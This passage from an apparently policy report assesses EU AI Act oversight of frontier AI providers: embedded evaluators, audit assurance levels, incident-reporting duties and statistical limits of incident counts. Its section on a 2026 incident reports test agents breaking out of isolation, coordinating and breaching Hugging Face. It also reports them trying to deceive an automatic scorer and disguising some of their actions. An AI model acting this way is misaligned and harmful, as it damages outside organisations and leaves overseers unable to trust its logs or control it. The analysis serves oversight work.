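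On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly subvert their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

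OpenAI's agreement with Apollo gives narrower access than GovAI proposed. The first column of terms below comes from Charnock and colleagues. The second draws on UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements.

| | GovAI's recommendation | Apollo's work at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | The same as employees in comparable roles, with reasons for any refusal | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI may withhold material on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |
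| Access to staff | The same as employees in comparable roles | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest others |
| Duration | Continuous | Four months |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least every quarter | Two reports |
| Redaction | Narrow right to remove sensitive information; evaluators state whether this affects their conclusions | OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |

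Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This meaningfully protects readers, who can at least learn that evidence is missing, but it will not help if an employee never gets to mention a problem.

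Critics focused on that possibility. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, accused the company of quietly abandoning Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

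Korbak and his two colleagues had a dispute with the company, but the published terms support their main point, since an employee does not normally need permission to talk to a co-worker. The assessments may still produce evidence that earlier outsiders could not obtain. For example, METR will be able to sample intermediate versions of the model and records from a major training run.

The commentator thezvi also objected that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Compliance with the framework is the easiest of the four questions to answer, and Amodei had presented it as a main purpose of embedded evaluation. A report that finds no subversion in Apollo's sample would therefore not show whether OpenAI's staff respond to alarms as company policy requires.

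The AI Office plans an online workshop on embedded evaluations for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November asks what access and duration would be appropriate, on what grounds a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether a regulator should grade embedded evaluators. It also asks how to count an evaluator's confidential work when judging its experience. The answers could affect enforcement, because the Code requires state-of-the-art methods and the AI Office describes the workshop as an exchange of views on the state of the art. The call does not commit the AI Office to making embedded evaluation compulsory.

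### Levels of assurance

A four-month audit by six people and a three-day document review could both conclude "we found no serious problems". To help readers tell them apart, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a US nonprofit, has proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, described in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) by its founder Miles Brundage and colleagues. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, AAL-4, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

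The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-4 audit could establish with high confidence that a model is dangerous.

Passing an audit is stronger evidence when the audit is deeper. Suppose one company in ten hides a serious problem, and honest companies always pass. If a short audit detects 30% of the hidden problems, a company that passes still has a 7.2% chance of hiding one, compared with 10% before the audit. If a deeper audit detects 90%, the chance after a pass falls to 1.1%. If one company passed the short audit and another passed the deeper one, announcing only that both passed would conceal most of this difference.

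Nobody yet knows how often auditors detect the faults that exist. Researchers could estimate this by planting known faults. For example, a developer could hide a harmful agent's logs among ordinary ones, and researchers could count how often auditors find them. Until someone does this on a large scale, an assurance level indicates how hard the auditors looked and what they could see, but not how likely they were to find a problem if there was one.

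Full access does not make weak tests more informative. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. An auditor with full access can confirm that a company reported its score correctly without learning how the score relates to real harm.

### Requirements outside the EU

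American legislators have so far focused on compliance and on the auditors. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the law's main section. That section requires them to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. An audit of whether a developer published and followed such a framework is valuable, but Alder could pass it.

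California enacted two laws on AI evaluators in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators, and the other law sets standards for the "independent verification organizations" that would employ them. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit. California therefore began organising the profession before settling what evaluators should do. Starting with a registry has some merit because it makes conflicts of interest easier to trace. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan noted that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess.

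Two recent pledges are less specific. The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 committed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. In November, six governments and ten AI companies backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", in which the companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models.

| Measure | Status | What it provides for |
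|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | A yearly independent audit of large developers' compliance |
| California AB 1405 | Law | A registry of evaluators |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge by six companies | An external auditor or evaluator to assess safety practices |
| Paris call | Voluntary pledge by governments and companies | Some independent testing of models |

BetaKit reports that Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed the Paris call, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce it. OpenAI says its agreements with the four evaluators fulfil its commitment under the White House accord. This is plausible, because the accord does not promise employee-like access. Judging a company only by the weaker of two promises would make its record look better than it is.

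None of the four measures in the table sets a level of risk that an auditor must confirm. SB 315 has the clearest obligation, but it mainly produces evidence about compliance. The pledges could lead to deeper work on the models themselves, though a company can choose the scope and can withdraw if it accepts the damage to its reputation.

### How the AI Office assesses providers

The AI Office is better placed than a hired evaluator to ask all four questions, because it doesn't depend on a contract that the provider can end. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require documents and other information needed to show compliance. If that information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, which also allows it to investigate systemic risks directly. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU.

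The European Commission first used its power to request information in August 2026. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and Mätzler to 24 August. The earlier date is more likely for a formal mailing because it was a Monday, while 29 August was a Saturday.

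Sources also disagree about who received which questions. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq links that number to the questions about training data and copyright. Mondaq's account is more detailed and fits the law better, because fewer companies are likely to provide models with systemic risk. The number of recipients should therefore not be treated as the number of safety investigations. Arab 48 also notes that receiving a request does not mean a company has been found to have broken the law.

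Staff shortages may limit how many investigations the AI Office can carry out. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people, and a Commission official later told Soares that its AI safety team had 38. If the unit divided its time equally among ten providers, each would get fewer than four people, while METR has six at Anthropic alone. The office can instead concentrate on providers whose Model Reports look weak or inconsistent.

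The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts for a scientific panel that can alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on evaluation methods. According to ECO's *Comissão Europeia vai criar estrutura para avaliar modelos de IA* (2026), the Commission also plans to invite bids for an EU facility to evaluate models, with a focus on cybersecurity. The facility should start work in 2027. One reason the Commission gave is that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. When Anthropic's Mythos appeared, AISI was among the first to assess it, while most European bodies had no access.

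Mondaq describes powers to demand information from model providers and evaluate their models. It also describes powers to interview people and inspect premises, but these concern certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, which are a separate category in the Act. An embedded evaluator may therefore learn more from informal conversations with a developer's staff than the regulator can, although the evaluator cannot order changes. Giving evaluators a right to report serious problems to the AI Office would combine their access to staff with the regulator's power to order changes.

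### What the audits of large platforms suggest

The EU has some experience of auditing vague duties to reduce systemic risk. Under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, very large platforms and search engines must assess risks such as harm to elections or children, then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. They must also pay for an independent audit every year. NTIA notes that auditors must have no conflicts of interest with the company, and that their independence depends partly on the services they sold it in the previous 12 months. Under a similar rule for AI, Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would at least require close examination.

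Auditors give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must explain why if they cannot reach one. A platform that receives an opinion other than positive has a month to explain how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations and to justify rejecting any of them.

The first reports, which platforms published in late 2024, contained both positive and negative conclusions. Some auditors declined to conclude on duties that the Commission was already investigating at the same company. An auditor that approves a practice shortly before the regulator condemns it risks its reputation, but declining left readers without an independent opinion on some of the most disputed duties.

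Auditors could assess concrete duties more easily. They can check whether a platform has a working button for reporting illegal content, or whether it published a required document. To decide whether its measures against election interference are "effective", they need a way to quantify interference and an estimate of how much would have occurred without those measures. The Commission's rules on audit methods require platforms to give auditors the benchmarks the platforms use to monitor their own compliance. An auditor with no better benchmark can end up judging a company by its own definition of success.

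Critics object that the platform chooses and pays the auditor and supplies much of the standard it is audited against, so a positive opinion may show only that the company met its own expectations, as in Alder's case. Defenders can reply that a yearly audit forces the company to write those expectations down, where regulators and researchers can criticize them. Auditors also learn from earlier rounds, and the regulator can replace poor benchmarks once it has seen several companies' versions.

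Both arguments apply to AI providers, but the platforms can count posts, complaints and removals every day, which gives an auditor plenty of data with which to test a claim about moderation. An auditor of a model's biological risk has no comparable record of attacks. Requiring annual audits of AI providers would therefore produce useful evidence about their conduct sooner than about the size of the risk, unless auditors can also compare the providers' estimates with real incidents and patterns of use.

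## What incidents and usage data show

An incident can reveal a path to harm that no tester thought of, and usage records can show whether people behave as a provider assumed in its risk model. But serious incidents are rare, companies detect only some of them, and companies may report more of them even as fewer occur.

### What providers have to report

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Samwald and colleagues added serious cybersecurity breaches and set a deadline for each kind of incident.

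| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The first report describes the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report analysing the root cause is due within 60 days of the resolution.

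The deadlines run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors badly gets more time. The Code partly offsets this by requiring providers to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Engineers and contractors can also alert the AI Office through an anonymous channel, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

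The Commission published a template for reports of serious incidents on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). But three months later, Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least*, found that the criteria for which incidents are serious enough to report were still partly unspecified, so two providers could classify the same event differently. The Code also doesn't require anyone to publish incident reports, so the public learns mainly of incidents that a company, a victim or a journalist discloses.

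### Monitoring how people use a model

Post-market monitoring covers the period from a model's release until its provider withdraws it. Under Measure 3.5, the provider gathers information on the model's capabilities, behaviour and effects to find out whether a risk it accepted has become unacceptable. The suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, searches of known malware and public forums, and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs. The provider must also monitor the model in any products it runs that are built on it.

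At a meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained to companies that had signed the Code how analysing the use of models after release can contribute to systemic-risk assessments and complement earlier tests (CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, 2026).

Incident and usage data can replace assumptions in a risk model with observations. Suppose a provider assumed that 50 accounts a month would seek help with ransomware, but its monitors find 400. If the other factors stay the same, expected harm is eight times the original estimate.

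The provider also needs to know what its monitors miss. Reviewers can read a random sample of the conversations that no monitor flagged. If they find misuse in 2 of 10,000, and the service handles 50 million such conversations a month, the best estimate is 10,000 missed cases a month. The 95% interval is wide, from about 1,200 to 36,000, because the sample contains only two cases.

Usage data give better evidence about attempts than about results. A provider may see someone ask for ransomware code but not learn whether a hospital later paid a ransom. It also can't follow people who switch to another company's model after a refusal, or directly observe what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

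### Why a falling count may mean little

Suppose a regulator counts three serious incidents in the year before a duty takes effect and one in the year after. If the duty changed nothing, and the incidents were independent, each of the four was equally likely to happen in either year. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide them between the two years. In one of these the second year has no incidents, and in four it has exactly one:

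P(at most one in the second year) = (1 + 4)/16 ≈ 31%

A fall at least as large as the one from three incidents to one would happen by chance almost a third of the time. Even a fall from four incidents to none would happen by chance about 6% of the time. A fall from 12 to 4 is the same percentage drop as from three to one, but a fall at least that large would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

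Incidents are often not independent, which makes small counts even less informative. One mistake in setting up a test can lead to breaches at several companies, and a regulator could count these as several incidents or as one failure. The Code lets a provider combine similar incidents that happen close together into one report, so there may be fewer reports than incidents.

Better detection can also make reported incidents rise while true incidents fall. If true incidents fall from 100 to 60 and the share that companies detect rises from 10% to 40%, reports rise from 10 to 24. Reports would also rise to 24 if true incidents rose to 240 and detection stayed at 10%.

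Two separate sources can help estimate the number of missing incidents. Suppose a provider's monitors find 24 incidents, outside researchers find 15, and six are on both lists. The provider found six of the researchers' 15, or 40%, so its 24 are probably about 40% of all incidents, which would make the total about 60. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if both groups tend to find the same conspicuous incidents.

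A count also needs a denominator, such as the number of users or the hours that AI agents worked. If incidents rise from 10 to 20 while agents' working time grows from 1 million hours to 10 million, the rate falls from 10 to 2 per million hours. The safeguards may have improved a great deal, but incidents have still doubled. The rate can also mislead if agents become more capable, because each incident may then do more damage.

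### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident of 2026 began while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

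OpenAI published its own technical report in August, which gives the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet in ways OpenAI had not allowed, and an internal team notices some of this activity | The training-related activity does not lead to a company-wide response |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to agents in the hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
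| 5 July | Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI takes the service offline, makes repairs and resumes hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach | OpenAI asks the next day whether the breach affects its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to evidence linking its agents to the breach | OpenAI stops the test, informs Hugging Face and goes public on 21 July |

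Hugging Face detected the breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role ten days after the attack began, but one day after finding the link. If the Code's five-day deadline applied, OpenAI had until 25 July to report. If OpenAI had treated the compromise it found on 5 July as a serious breach by its models, a report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face.

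It isn't clear that the duty applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that Article 55 covers models placed on the market, but OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. The Act's introductory text supports a broader reading, since ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115* mentions serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". The Code also extends incident tracking to a model's entire life, so ignoring what happens before release is hard to justify.

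Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also said that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for. Staff had received the 27 June alert in time and still let the test continue.

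Earlier assessments had covered part of this path to harm. OpenAI's network controls were meant to stop unauthorised connections, so the company had considered that a model might reach systems outside the test, but it had not expected agents from separate tests to cooperate. Testing the finished product might have missed the danger too, because in OpenAI's later experiments the instructions and software used in its products reduced the tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

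The agents did little damage compared with the access they gained. They obtained production credentials and copied four private code repositories, but the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the hacking tests, according to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). A record of damage alone would make the incident look minor, although a criminal with the same access could have done much more harm.

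### What the outside investigation added

OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it. Hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents that are trying to manipulate the scoring.

The investigators also found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be correct if they refer to different records. Until someone resolves the difference, logs of agents' behaviour are less reliable evidence than they appear.

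OpenAI's data also show why the choice of denominator matters for incident rates. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A developer that removed impossible tasks might see far fewer incidents per agent-hour, even if its models were just as willing to break rules when they got stuck.

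The investigation was limited to a period that OpenAI chose, and it did not cover earlier events in training or the company's planned repairs. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, though they said these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

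Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future. This concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by the report's conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

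### Other breaches in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The test environments were supposed to be isolated, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April, so the public may have learned of the earliest breach at least three months after it happened.

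In this case the assessment itself made the harm possible. A provider can accurately measure a model's hacking skill and still cause a breach if it doesn't check that the practice targets are isolated. A high score on such a test is a reason to run the next one more carefully.

Officials said in The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies told the Commission about their incidents before disclosing them publicly. The regulator therefore knew more at that point than was public.

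In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web reports that outside researchers discovered this and that none of the monitoring in place had caught it. OpenAI later filed a serious-incident report with the EU. The filing is evidence that the reporting channel works once somebody has found an incident, but the people who found this one had no duty to look for it.

### Near misses and other early signs

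The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses are useful because they are more common than serious incidents. Suppose a company's near misses fall from 200 one year to 120 the next, while its serious incidents fall from two to one. The fall in serious incidents could easily be chance, but the fall in near misses almost certainly isn't.

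Fewer near misses mean less harm only if the share that turns into serious incidents stays about the same. If near misses fall from 200 to 120 but that share rises from 1% to 3% because agents have become more capable, serious incidents would rise from 2 to 3.6 on average. Companies also differ in what they record. A team that encourages staff to report every suspicious event will record more near misses than one that punishes them for bad news.

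Near misses can also cause later incidents. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had trained during weeks when agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one of its training runs, probably because the training rewarded them. An internal team had noticed some of this activity in May. If OpenAI had stopped it then, the model might not have learned some of the behaviour it used in July.

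The Code requires providers to consider near misses when they identify risks and review their safety frameworks. Reports on serious incidents must also include any connected patterns, such as data on near misses. But the Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss by itself, so the AI Office may learn of near misses only after the harm has happened. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the Hugging Face investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last.

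Public databases collect incidents from many companies, which helps researchers see patterns that no single provider would notice. One of the best known is the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which relies largely on news coverage. In its draft guidance for high-risk AI systems, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the European Commission seeks to align EU incident monitoring with the OECD's framework where possible.

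News coverage favours sudden harm with an identifiable victim. A gradual loss of trust in elections has no obvious date or headline, while a minor failure at a famous company may attract dozens of articles. Internal events are rarely covered. A count of public incidents made in June 2026 would have included none of the activity that OpenAI disclosed in August, although some of it had begun months earlier.

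Developers also publish reports on misuse they have found and stopped. These can reveal a new kind of fraud or cyberattack before it appears in crime statistics, but the developer chooses which cases to describe and knows only about those it detected. If one company publishes 40 cases and another none, the second may have safer users, weaker monitoring or a legal department that is stricter about publication. A regulator could learn more if both companies disclosed how many accounts they examined, how they selected them and how many cases they found in a random sample of accounts.

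### Two readings of the record

The 2026 incidents are evidence that the duties failed to prevent harm. Companies that had signed the Code let their models break into other organisations' systems almost a year after the duties began to apply to new models. OpenAI had several opportunities to stop its agents, and outsiders found two of the breaches described here before the company did. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack "has been silence".

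The same record can support the view that disclosure has begun to work. The Commission heard from both companies before the public did. OpenAI filed a report on the wiki and published a detailed account of its mistakes, part of which outside investigators corrected. Officials in Brussels may have been acting without saying so publicly. But much of this disclosure came after someone else had found the problem, and companies might have disclosed as much without a legal duty.

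Preventing incidents and disclosing them are different aims, so both readings could be correct. Regulators can't tell whether prevention is improving unless they know how detection has changed. Planting known faults in agents' logs can test auditors, and repeating it each year would also show what share of the faults a company's monitors find. If that share rose from 10% to 40% while reports rose from 10 to 24, this would suggest that the actual number of incidents had fallen from about 100 to 60.

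The dates of internal warnings would also help. At OpenAI, 14 days passed between the alert of 27 June and the start of the attack on Hugging Face. If the reporting system is working, the time from first warning to containment should shorten, and providers should discover a larger share of incidents themselves. Regulators would need these dates for near misses as well as serious incidents, because otherwise the comparison would leave out the cases in which someone acted in time.

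Providers would also have to report how long agents worked, what tools they could use and which safeguards were active. A regulator could learn little about either a customer's chatbot or an unrestricted hacking test from an incident rate that combines them. Splitting the data leaves fewer incidents in each group, so the AI Office would have to combine data from several years or companies before it could trust a trend.

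Finally, the AI Office could compare each incident with the provider's most recent Model Report. If an incident follows a scenario the provider rated as unlikely, that suggests the estimate was too low, though a single case may be bad luck. An incident that follows no listed scenario points to a gap in how the provider identifies risks. Christoph noted that aviation and drug regulators already use incident data to adjust tests, but that no system yet uses incidents from across AI companies to improve their evaluations. The AI Office receives both incident reports and Model Reports from the Code's signatories, so it could start with the incidents they have already reported.

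## Whether the law itself has reduced risk

If incidents became rarer and providers' estimates of harm proved accurate, that would be good evidence that risk had fallen. The law would account for only the part of that reduction that companies would not have achieved without it.

### Why the usual methods struggle

The most reliable way to measure a law's effect would be to apply it to companies chosen by lottery and compare them with the rest. Legislators almost never do this, so economists look for a group that the law happens not to cover. In a difference-in-differences study, they compare how much each group changed:

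effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

The answer is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

Systemic-risk duties leave hardly any uncovered group for comparison, because Article 55 took effect for every provider's new models on the same day. Only a handful of companies build these models, so one unusual year at one company can look like an effect of the law.

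Comparing countries doesn't help much, because providers usually release the same model worldwide. If a European duty leads OpenAI to improve a filter, users in Boston get the better filter too. An analyst comparing Boston with Brussels would find no difference and could wrongly conclude that the duty had done nothing.

Comparing the years before and after the law can understate its effect. Anthropic introduced stricter protections against weapons misuse with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT agent that July, both before the duties applied. They may have acted partly because they knew the duties were coming, in which case the "before" figures already include some of the law's effect. Rising capabilities can also hide a benefit by adding risk over the same period.

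### Signatories and Meta

Meta refused to sign the Code, so one possible comparison is between Meta and the companies that signed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. The institute collects public documents and survey answers, and seven outside experts give grades from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each expert decides how to weight the indicators, and the institute averages the grades.

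The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) provides a baseline from July 2025, just before the duties applied.

| Company | Signed the Safety and Security chapter | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| xAI | Yes | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Meta | No | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |

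The four signatories' scores fell by 0.03 on average and Meta's rose by 0.26, so the difference-in-differences estimate is −0.29. Taken literally, this means that signing the Code lowered companies' scores.

That would be a bad inference. Most of the gap comes from xAI, which didn't answer the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition and may have lost points for it. Without xAI, the estimate shrinks to −0.11. Even if signing made no difference, Meta would have the largest rise among five companies one time in five by chance.

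The index also isn't independent of the Code, because signing the Code is one of its 37 indicators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the panel finished its 2025 scoring before it could count OpenAI's commitment to sign, so part of OpenAI's later gain could come from the signature itself. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the 2026 edition on 3 June, two months before the Commission could fine anyone.

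The main confounder is that Meta chose not to sign the Code, and a company that objects to it may differ from the others in many ways that affect its safety work. Meta also has to comply with Article 55 whether it signs or not, so the comparison can at best isolate the effect of the Code. If the law had improved practice equally at all five companies, the estimate would be zero.

There is some sign of such a shared effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta and the four signatories in the table all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. But Mistral signed the whole Code and came last in 2026 with a score of 0.33, so a signature alone does not reliably indicate a company's practice.

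### Models released before and after August 2025

Models released before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, so a researcher could compare the last models released before that date with the first released after it. For instance, xAI released Grok 4 a few weeks before the date, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. GPT-5 was better documented, but this may not be due to the law, because OpenAI already routinely published long system cards.

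Comparing models from the same company avoids this problem but leaves few cases. Widening the window from a few weeks to a year adds more models, but the newer ones will be more capable. Capability is the main confounder because a more capable model can do more harm and also triggers stronger safeguards under the company's own policy. Adjusting for capability would help only partly. AISI found that resistance to attack depends more on the money and effort developers put in than on capability. Both money and effort can increase over time for reasons unrelated to the law.

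The comparison could also miss a real effect. If a provider improves its account monitoring so that a new model complies, the same system probably protects its older models too. Both groups then get safer, and the difference between them stays the same. Providers can also choose their release dates, so one with a poorly documented model could hurry to release it before a deadline.

### Scores for written frameworks

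Researchers can also track companies' commitments over time. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (the company doesn't mention it) to 100% (exemplary), and gave equal weight to four areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it.

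Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that adopted the best provisions from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it was willing to accept.

The companies' scores have barely changed. Earlier in 2025, SaferAI rated Anthropic at 35%, OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. In the later study, xAI scored 16% and the others were within a point of their earlier ratings. Differences this small could easily come from the scorers' judgement.

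But this is a weak test of the law. The Anthropic framework in the study dates from May 2025, before the duties applied. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues left it out because the older document was more comprehensive. If companies put their new legal commitments in separate documents, a study of their main frameworks will miss them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, though the researchers disclosed this.

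These scores are a process measure, so even a large rise would not show that risk had fallen. Stelling and colleagues recorded whether a commitment was present, and they acknowledge that they could not tell whether it was well designed or kept. Suppose a company with the median overall score improves its governance score from the median of 20% to 75%, the best in the study. Governance counts for a quarter of the total, so the company's overall score rises by almost 14 points, to about 32%. It would nearly match OpenAI's score by describing a risk officer, an internal audit and a board committee, without changing any of its filters. Those arrangements might prevent harm later, but the score would rise as soon as the company published the document describing them.

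Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute graded companies directly against the Code. The institute gave its panel a list of relevant provisions from the Code and American state laws as background, and SaferAI suggested mapping its criteria to the Code in future work. Their rubrics also rank companies differently. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study because its written commitments were firmer, but much lower in the institute's index, which also covers research and testing.

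Broader measures have worsened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 score of 37. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, so some of the fall may reflect companies putting less effort into the exercise. In the safety index, four of the eight companies with a previous grade did worse in July 2026 than in the winter edition, three stayed the same, and only Meta improved.

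The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the voluntary system eroded before governments had durably replaced it. An opponent of the duties can point out that the pledges weakened while the EU rules were in force. A supporter can answer that competition is intensifying and the pledges might have weakened further without the rules. Competition is the main confounder in any trend over these years, and the trend data can't separate its effect from the law's.

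The law has almost certainly changed what companies write down. The effects easiest to attribute to it are documents that companies write because of the rules, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and signatories' Model Reports.

### The pauses and the shelved release

In 2026, during the first two months of EU enforcement, OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a release. These decisions were costly, so they are better evidence of changed conduct than a new document would be.

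| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | | Gains the power to investigate and fine providers |
| 18 August | Announces that it has paused some training for two weeks | |
| 24 August | | Sends its first formal requests for information |
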